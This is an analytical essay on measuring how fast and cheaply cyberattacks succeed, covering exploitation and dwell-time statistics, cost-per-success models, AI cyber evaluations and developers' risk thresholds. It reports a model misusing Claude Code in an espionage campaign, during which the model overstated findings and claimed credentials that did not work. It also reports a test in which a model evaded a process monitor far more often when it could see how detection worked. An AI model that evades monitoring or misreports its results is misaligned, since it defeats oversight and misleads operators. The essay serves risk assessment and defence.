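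The dates are also rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and investigators often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter. Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws appeared in public advisories before they entered the catalogue, so defenders may have had warning of some flaws counted as exploited "before publication".

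A larger problem is that all of these averages are solvers-only comparisons, because they count only flaws known to have been exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. The other flaws are censored, meaning they are not known to have been exploited so far. On a survival curve for all published flaws, the median time to exploitation would be "not reached", because fewer than half have been exploited.

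The median age of newly exploited flaws can also fall when no flaw is exploited any sooner. Suppose attackers start exploiting 1% of flaws in their first month and another 1% in their thirteenth. If vendors publish 1,000 flaws every month, attackers start exploiting ten new flaws and ten old ones each month. If publication doubles, they start exploiting 20 new flaws and ten old ones the next month. The median age drops to one month, although each flaw's risk of exploitation hasn't changed.

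The number of flaws published grew by 45% in six months. Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. A newly published flaw was therefore less likely to be exploited in its first month. Flaws that AI helped to find look similar so far. Attackers have exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), though many of the others are recent and may yet be exploited.

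CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) measures the time from the publication of a proof of concept (working code that demonstrates an attack) to exploitation. Among flaws with a public proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed from January to June 2026 came within 48 hours. This figure is probably too high, because the count ends in June and a proof of concept from late June can only contribute quick cases. Some of the activity may also be harmless. After one Linux flaw became public in April, about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were people testing the public code, though CrowdStrike also found activity linked to Belarus after just over 20 hours.

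Attackers were getting faster before AI agents could hack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reports Mandiant's finding that attackers' average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. CrowdStrike also says the trend predates frontier AI models, but expects the models to shorten the times further.

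### From first access to movement

CrowdStrike calls the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another machine "breakout time". It reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes and a reduction in time of about 40%.

Average breakout time leaves out intruders whom defenders catch before they move to another machine. Suppose four intruders would need 10, 20, 40 and 120 minutes, an average of 47.5. If defenders start removing intruders after an hour, the slowest one disappears from the data and the average drops to about 23 minutes, even though no attacker has become faster. Faster defenders can therefore lower the average, and published breakout times don't show how much of the fall has this cause.

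Attackers can also save time by dividing the labour. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to another group, which may install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason appears to be that the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, instead of selling the access on underground markets. The 22 seconds is the delay between the two groups, not the time needed to hack a network.

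Moving to another machine is also only an early step in an attack. Sophos reports that intruders take 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server, which controls accounts and permissions across a Windows network. Mandiant's human testers needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, according to Google Cloud (2024). An agent that needs 15 hours to take over a simulated network would be slow compared with the 29 minutes for moving to another machine and fast compared with the five to seven days, so a study should use the human figure that has the same endpoint as the agent's task.

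### Detection

Incident responders call the time from compromise to detection "dwell time". Mandiant's median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, while Sophos' median fell to three days. The companies have different clients and see different attackers. Mandiant's cases included many espionage intrusions and many North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, and each group had a median of 122 days. Sophos attributes its lower figure to attackers' movements and to defenders reacting more quickly, especially among clients whose networks it monitors.

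Dwell time can be short because the attacker revealed the intrusion, without defenders noticing anything. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually because the attacker wanted money. If AI helped ransomware groups finish sooner, their victims would hear from them sooner, and dwell times would fall even if detection had not improved.

None of these figures includes undetected intrusions. Suppose attackers break into 100 networks and defenders eventually discover 40 of the intrusions, half of them within 14 days. The reported median is 14 days. But 60 intrusions are never discovered, so a survival curve for all 100 networks would never fall below 0.6 and the true median is "not reached". Long intrusions are also hard to date because the earliest logs may have been deleted. Intrusions using a hidden backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted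 393 days on average, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days.

Public records don't show how long real attacks take. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database with a field called "time to compromise". Every entry in that field repeated the date of the incident, so the field didn't show how long the attack took. Only 150 incidents had an exact time to discovery, with a mean of 198 days, and only five had an exact time for when data left the network. The data end in 2016, but newer industry reports still don't record when an attacker started work.

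### Patching

The patching data come closest to the methods that trials should use, because Qualys followed each known exploited flaw on each machine and plotted the share still open each week, which is a survival curve for defenders. At 28 days, 35% were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024, and about 9% remained open in the long run. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days. Abbasi blames the volume of work, which grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million machine-level cases in four years. He also argues that only automated patching, which Qualys sells, can solve this.

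Verizon's median patching time of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching. SecurityWeek reports that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, and if most flaws were never fully patched, the median over all of them can't be 43 days. That would make the figure another solvers-only result, which understates how long attackers have. It also seems to measure the time until the last affected machine is patched, which would explain why it is so much longer than the nine days.

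CISA (2026) responded on 10 June 2026 by ordering US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and letting them defer the rest. Garrity says the shortest deadline is three days. According to CyberScoop, agencies should give priority to flaws that are on publicly exposed systems, give an attacker control, show evidence of real attacks, or can be exploited fully automatically. AI agents may automate more attacks, which would put more flaws on the short deadline.

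### Operator effort in AI-assisted campaigns

None of these clocks measures labour. The best-known evidence on labour is Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

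Neither estimate is in hours, and converting them requires knowing how long each step takes. Suppose an attack consists of 1,000 operations. By hand, 850 of them are scans that take a minute each and 150 are judgments that take 20 minutes each, for a total of 64 hours. An AI that does all the scans performs 85% of the operations but saves only 14 hours, or 22% of the labour. If every operation took the same time by hand, it would save 85%. The decision points are just as hard to convert to hours, because approving a step might take two minutes or an afternoon of reading.

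Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have credentials that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its claims, and this checking can be a large part of the cost, as it was in the ARTEMIS test.

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Some also doubted that the attackers could get so much reliable work from a model that often fails ordinary users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story because it sells the model, and nobody else could check its evidence, which included the attackers' prompts. The estimate is a useful sign that a group tried to run attacks this way, but it is weak evidence of how much labour the group saved.

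The unknown preparation time also matters. If the group spent 300 hours building its system and used it on 30 targets, preparation would add ten hours per target, or 75 hours per success if only four attacks succeeded.

The 2026 reports add examples but don't give the working time needed to fill this gap. Mandiant describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for access tokens. In such a case, the victim probably pays for the AI's computing. CrowdStrike describes attackers using stolen access to AI models, including one campaign that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Cost estimates based on list prices for AI tokens will be too high for groups like these.

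CrowdStrike also reports that a criminal group called SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group uses voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into giving up access. That time excludes any research on the employee and any failed calls, and CrowdStrike doesn't attribute the speed to AI.

Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) likewise found that AI made little difference that year apart from phishing and other scams. Both judgments are about what caused intrusions, and attackers who used AI to save labour could leave the same traces as those who didn't. Investigators see what happened on the victim's network, but they seldom know how many people worked on the attack.

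Field data also lack a comparison group. Hacking groups that adopt AI may already be better organised, and the data don't show how long they would have taken without it. AI companies could fill part of the gap in labour data. Their logs contain the time of every operator message, so they could publish the number of hours in which a person was active, along with the numbers of targets and successes. Those hours would leave out work done away from the model.

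## When do speed and cost matter more for risk than the success rate?

Speed and cost matter more than the success rate when the attacker would run out of time or money first. Money is usually the limit for a criminal who can choose among thousands of small companies, and time is the limit for an intruder in a closely watched network. The success rate matters more for a government agency that wants to enter one particular network, if it has plenty of time and money and lacks only a way in.

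| Kind of attack | Main shortage | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass attack on many similar targets | Money, then targets | Budget ÷ cost per success |
| Race against detection or repair | Time | Share of attempts that succeed before the deadline |
| Attack on one valuable target | A way in | Whether the attacker can break the target at all |

### Mass attacks

If every attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *B* buys

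expected successes = B ÷ (c ÷ p).

In the invented trial of twenty attempts, a success cost $870 for people alone and $468 for the team. At those rates, $10,000 buys about 11 successes by people alone or 21 by the team.

An attempt is worth making only if its expected payoff exceeds its cost, which means the payoff from each success, *V*, must exceed the cost per success, c ÷ p. At a payoff of $500, people working alone lose $370 per success and the team earns $32, so only the team has a financial reason to attack. Its margin is so thin that a small error in the cost estimate would erase it.

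Cheaper attacks can therefore put new victims at risk, but the effect depends on how much each victim is worth to the attacker. Suppose 100 companies would each yield $1,000, another 1,000 would yield $500, and 10,000 would yield $100. At $870 per success, only the first 100 are worth attacking. At $468, 1,100 are. Cutting the cost to $198 adds no companies, but cutting it below $100 adds 10,000.

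In a mass attack, halving the cost of an attempt has the same effect as doubling its success rate. But a 40% success rate can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, while costs can fall much further. An agent that succeeded in only 5% of attempts, at $2 each, would have one-eighth the success rate of people working alone. Yet it would cost $40 per success, so $10,000 would buy 250 successes, compared with 11 for people working alone. A study that reported only success rates would rank the agent last, even though it is the more dangerous attacker.

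The agent needs 5,000 targets to get those 250 successes. With *N* targets and one attempt at each, the formula becomes

expected successes = the smaller of B ÷ (c ÷ p) and N × p.

With 15 targets, the expected number of successes is six for people working alone, 12 for the team and fewer than one for the cheap agent. None of them would use up the $10,000, so the difference comes from their success rates. The agent would have more successes than people working alone only if there were more than about 230 targets.

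Criminals have to launder stolen money before they can spend it, which can also limit how many intrusions are worth carrying out. Suppose each success yields $2,000 and a group can launder $20,000 a month. It has no use for more than ten successes a month, which cost $8,700 for people alone and $4,680 for the team. AI raises the group's monthly profit from $11,300 to $15,320, but the number of victims stays at ten. The risk to victims would rise only if the extra profit attracted more criminals or paid for more laundering.

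### Races against detection

When defenders will remove the attacker at a known time *d*, what counts is the share of attempts that succeed by then, which is one minus the survival curve at *d*. If the detection time varies, the chance of success is

(1/n) × Σ G(tᵢ),

where *n* is the number of attempts, the sum runs over the attempts that succeeded, tᵢ is the time each one took, and G(t) is the chance that defenders have not detected the attacker by time *t*. The last two rows of the table assume a constant detection rate.

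| When defenders remove the attacker | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 hours | 20% | 30% |
| After 4 hours | 40% | 40% |
| After 8 hours | 40% | 80% |
| Half caught within 1 hour | 9% | 14% |
| Half caught within 4 hours | 26% | 44% |

The agent gives the team a small advantage when the deadline is two hours, none when it is four and a large one when it is eight, so the three results could not all be predicted from a single speedup figure.

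Becoming faster has the same effect as getting a longer deadline. If an agent doubled everyone's speed, as many people would succeed within two hours as now succeed within four. For people working alone, the two-hour success rate would rise from 20% to 40%. Doubling their speed wouldn't help with a four-hour deadline, because nobody working alone succeeded between hours four and eight. The effect with an eight-hour deadline is unknown because the trial stopped before hour 16. Extra speed helps most when many attempts would otherwise succeed just after the deadline.

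The calculation assumes that defenders are equally likely to notice both arms, which a study can check only by recording detections in each.

Median figures from incident reports suggest that defenders often take days to notice an intrusion. In those cases, both arms in the invented trial would finish before defenders noticed, so the success rates of 40% and 80% would matter more than speed. A difference of hours matters in networks that defenders monitor around the clock.

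Attackers can also try to break into many machines before a flaw is repaired. Suppose defenders will close the flaw everywhere after nine days, and one operator works eight hours a day until then. An operator working alone at 14.5 hours per success can expect five successes in those 72 hours. A team operator who has to be present throughout can expect 12, at six hours per success. If the operator has to be present only a quarter of the time, the figure could reach 48, provided there are enough agents and targets. In this case, less labour per success means more victims, even if no single intrusion becomes faster.

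### One valuable target

Suppose a target is worth $10 million to an attacker who expects to spend $100,000 and has a 10% chance of ever breaking in. The expected gain is

q × V − C,

where *q* is the chance that the attacker can break the target at all, *V* its value and *C* the total spending. Halving the spending gains the attacker $50,000. Raising *q* from 10% to 20% gains $1 million. In a cure model, *q* corresponds to 1 − π, the share of attempts that would succeed if they had unlimited time.

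Speed matters little if the attacker is willing to come back next month. But the success rate in a short session is also a poor measure, because a modest limit can cut off an attempt that would eventually succeed, as it would have on AISI's simulated company network. To learn about attacks by patient attackers, a study should test a few very hard targets with large budgets and many repetitions.

Cost matters when it determines whether an attacker can try at all. Suppose an exploit takes $2 million of expert labour and AI cuts that to $40,000. An agency that could already afford the attack saves money, but a criminal group with $50,000 can now attempt it, so the group's success rate rises from zero.

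### The cost-collapse argument

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base their testing of AI models on the idea that speed and cost affect risk. They distinguish "capability uplift", which improves attackers' skills and lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. They also list new risks from AI systems that act on their own. Throughput uplift matters most in mass attacks and races against defenders, while capability uplift matters most for hard targets.

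Rodriguez and colleagues observe that some stages of an attack have always been expensive. For example, finding an unknown flaw can take specialists months, which only well-resourced groups could pay for. This cost has limited the scale and sophistication of attacks, but if AI automates much of the work, the barrier falls for everyone. They therefore consider a sharp change in the cost of such stages to be the main cyber risk from the most advanced models. They suggest tracking it the way economists track inflation, by repeatedly measuring the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

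To decide which costs to track, they carry out a bottleneck analysis:

1. Collect representative attacks, such as phishing, malicious software and the use of unknown flaws, and divide each into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.
2. Estimate what each stage costs a human attacker in time, labour and expertise, and how hard it is to repeat across many targets.
3. Mark as bottlenecks the stages where attackers face serious obstacles, and judge where AI could cut the cost drastically.
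4. Test AI models on those stages, measuring completion time against a baseline, the success rate, the skill the user needs, and how easily the model repeats the work on other targets.
5. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model, possibly weighting the stages by how common or critical they are.

The last step is the hardest to justify, because savings at different stages do not have the same effect on the cost of a whole attack. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a failure at any of them sends the attacker back to the start with a new target. The cost per success is then

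c₁/(p₁p₂p₃) + c₂/(p₂p₃) + c₃/p₃,

where *c* and *p* are the cost and the success probability of each stage. An early stage is expensive because the attacker pays for it again after every later failure. Let each stage cost $100, and let the probabilities be 90% for finding a suitable target, 10% for breaking in and 50% for taking over the network.

| What AI changes | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,422 |
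| Finding targets becomes free | $2,200 |
| Attempts to break in become free | $2,422 |
| Taking over the network becomes free | $4,222 |
| Breaking in succeeds half the time | $1,044 |

Making a stage free cuts the attack's total cost by 50%, 45% or 5%, depending on the stage, but an unweighted average of stage savings would count all three changes equally. Raising the success rate at the bottleneck cuts the total cost by 76%. Cost and success rate are therefore compatible explanations of the danger, since a higher success rate at one stage often makes the whole attack cheap.

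Rodriguez and colleagues based their attack chains partly on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. They then wrote 50 challenges and tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, allowing up to 30 commands per run. The model solved 12 challenges and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs (16%). It did best at avoiding detection and covering its tracks, solving 40% of those challenges, and worst at exploiting flaws, solving about 6%. The researchers concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one, and that AI at the time helped attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not enable disruptive change.

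Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring completion times against a human baseline, but the results they publish are solve rates, which do not test the argument about cost. Low solve rates are also weak evidence about the risk of mass attacks. The model exploited a flaw in a website's database queries in 44% of runs, or about one success for every 2.3 attempts. That rate might be enough for an attacker with a list of similarly weak websites, though the cost of compiling the list would count too.

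### The stages that stay slow

If AI speeds up only part of an attack and a share *s* of the work stays as slow as before, the whole attack can become at most 1/s times as fast. In the Idaho engineers' 2006 model, a beginner whose agent breached the weakest machine instantly would still need 61 days of work instead of the estimated 74.2, a saving of 18%.

This objection is a reason to look for bottlenecks, as Rodriguez and colleagues recommend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also advises companies to identify the critical stages where an attacker would need AI help or gain a significant advantage from it. The objection also depends on evidence that the slow stages will stay slow. The beginner in the Idaho example would spend nearly all of the 61 days learning to control the equipment, so an AI model that taught this skill could save far more time than one that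 only broke in. Laundering money and recruiting accomplices seem harder to automate, but trials that stop at a compromise don't test this.

### When defenders have AI too

Attackers and defenders can use the same models. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that models can both strengthen defences and enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". If AI halves the cost of each attempt, but the defenders' own AI fixes enough flaws to halve the success rate, the cost per success stays the same. A trial with fixed targets would measure the lower cost per attempt but not the effect of the defenders' fixes.

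Recent figures give some idea of what defenders could gain. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a model for vetted security workers in November 2026 and said its researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes.

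A patch stops every attacker from using a flaw, however cheap attacks have become, but only on systems where it has been installed. Organisations often leave known exploited flaws open for weeks. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws more than the installation of patches, defenders may benefit later than attackers do. The figures CNA reports are OpenAI's own counts. They don't include the cost or time per flaw, so nobody can use them to compare how much attackers and defenders gain.

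Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring defences on the same scale as attacks, by how much extra effort each defence requires of the attacker. In the three-stage example, a defence that cut the success rate of breaking in from 10% to 5% would raise the cost per success from $4,422 to $8,644, while one that doubled the cost of taking over the network would raise it to only $4,622.

### Tests without defenders

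An attacker who fails against an undefended target, such as AISI's simulated networks, can try again, but each failure against a real defender may raise an alarm.

If a failed attempt ends the attacker's access for good with probability *a*, the chance of eventually breaking into that target is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a).

With a 30% success rate and no alarms, a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually. The chance of success falls to 46% if half of all failures raise an alarm, and to 30% if every failure does. An attacker with an unlimited supply of similar targets still pays *c/p* per success, because an alarm only makes them move on sooner. But they use up about 2.2 targets per success when half of all failures raise an alarm. Alarms therefore have little effect on an attacker with plenty of targets, but they can stop one who wants a particular target.

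Long runs may make detection more likely. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's view that models that work longer on their own pave the way for brute-force attacks, which try many possibilities. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a digest of the same news, quotes a speaker it does not name as saying that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". The remark is an opinion and is not based on a measurement.

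Rodriguez and colleagues measured evasion on a small scale. Their model had to find a flag in a large file system without triggering a tool that watches for suspicious processes. It succeeded in 50% of runs when it could see how the detection worked, but in only 5% when it couldn't. When it had to encrypt the files instead, the rates were 44% and 10%. If each run cost the same, hiding the detection method would make a success about ten times as expensive in the first task and more than four times as expensive in the second. The test used automatic detection and an older model, so it doesn't show how newer agents would fare against human defenders. But it suggests that costs measured on undefended targets could be several times too low for defended ones.

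### How developers define dangerous cyber capability

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. If the main risk were a steep drop in the cost of hacking, we might expect the cyber thresholds in these frameworks to include a cost.

| Developer and text | Cyber threshold | Stated as |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Harm |
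| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Scale |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, "Critical" | Breaks hardened targets without human help | Success |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None in its table of thresholds | – |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. Cheaper and faster attacks count towards its threshold only to the extent that they add harm. Google also has lower "tracked" levels for some risks, covering harm that is significant but not severe, though it has none for cyberattacks.

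Mass attacks would have to be very large to cause "severe" harm. Google's cyber threshold has no dollar figure, but OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose criminals spend $1 million a year on attacks, and each success costs the victim $20,000. Lowering the cost per success from $870 to $468 would raise the annual damage from $23 million to about $43 million. For the same improvement to add $100 billion in damage, which is still below OpenAI's figure, criminals would have to spend about $5 billion a year. Cheap attacks on small companies could therefore do a great deal of damage without reaching such a threshold, although a single attack on a critical system could reach it.

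OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to the idea of throughput. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI says the danger is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. OpenAI considers cost when deciding which risks to track, by asking whether the same kind of attacker could already have caused the outcome at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists lower barriers to entry for malicious actors among the ways AI could enable large-scale attacks.

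The "Critical" level depends on what a model can do, whatever the cost. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An agent could therefore qualify even if each exploit took $1 million of computing, but breaking into thousands of poorly protected companies for $5 each would not be enough. This standard fits the threat from a patient attacker with one valuable target.

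In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold. GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the Firefox and Linux findings, has the same rating. But the rating depends heavily on what counts as hardened. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian summary of the model's safety documentation, reports that GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges in a test called FrontierCyber. It also reports that the model could not beat the fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. Even if those 15 were a random sample of similar targets, the model's success rate on such targets could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

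Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers or users). Its table of thresholds lists none for cyberattacks, so no trial result on hacking would by itself cross one. The policy covers only risks Anthropic regards as catastrophic, and the company addresses other concerns through its usage rules.

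All three developers use cost or speed to define thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Google requires a model to do the work of a research team at "approximately comparable" total cost. Anthropic allows a cost up to five times that of its human researchers. One of OpenAI's definitions requires a generation of model improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A similar cyber threshold could be an AI cost per success of a fifth of the human cost, measured on a stated set of targets and including the cost of failed attempts. Companies may have avoided setting such a threshold because the cost of human hacking is poorly measured, whereas they know what their own researchers cost.

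### The data each threshold would need

Google's threshold requires a comparison between people without generative AI and people with the model, as in RAND's randomised trial, but on targets where a compromise could do serious damage. The study would have to report the success rate and the cost per success in both arms. Analysts would then have to estimate how much attackers would spend, how they would respond to lower costs, and how much harm each success would do, because no trial can supply those figures. Ideally, both arms would face defenders, and the study would have to state whether those defenders had AI, because a baseline without generative AI could exclude it for attackers only or for defenders too.

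For OpenAI's High level, the most useful figure is operator-hours per success when the agent carries out complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets. If people need 14.5 hours per success and an operator with agents needs 15 minutes, labour is no longer the bottleneck, whatever the success rate. The study should also measure how many attacks one operator can supervise at once, since the framework is about scale. OpenAI hasn't said how large a reduction would count as removing a bottleneck.

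Testing for the Critical level requires many different hardened systems, large budgets and no human help. Speed matters only because a slow agent may need a long session limit. Results for each target are more useful than an average because the threshold requires success on "many" systems, which a hundred successes on one system would not show. Comparing the agent with people adds little, since the threshold concerns what the agent can do alone.

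These requirements may change soon. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).
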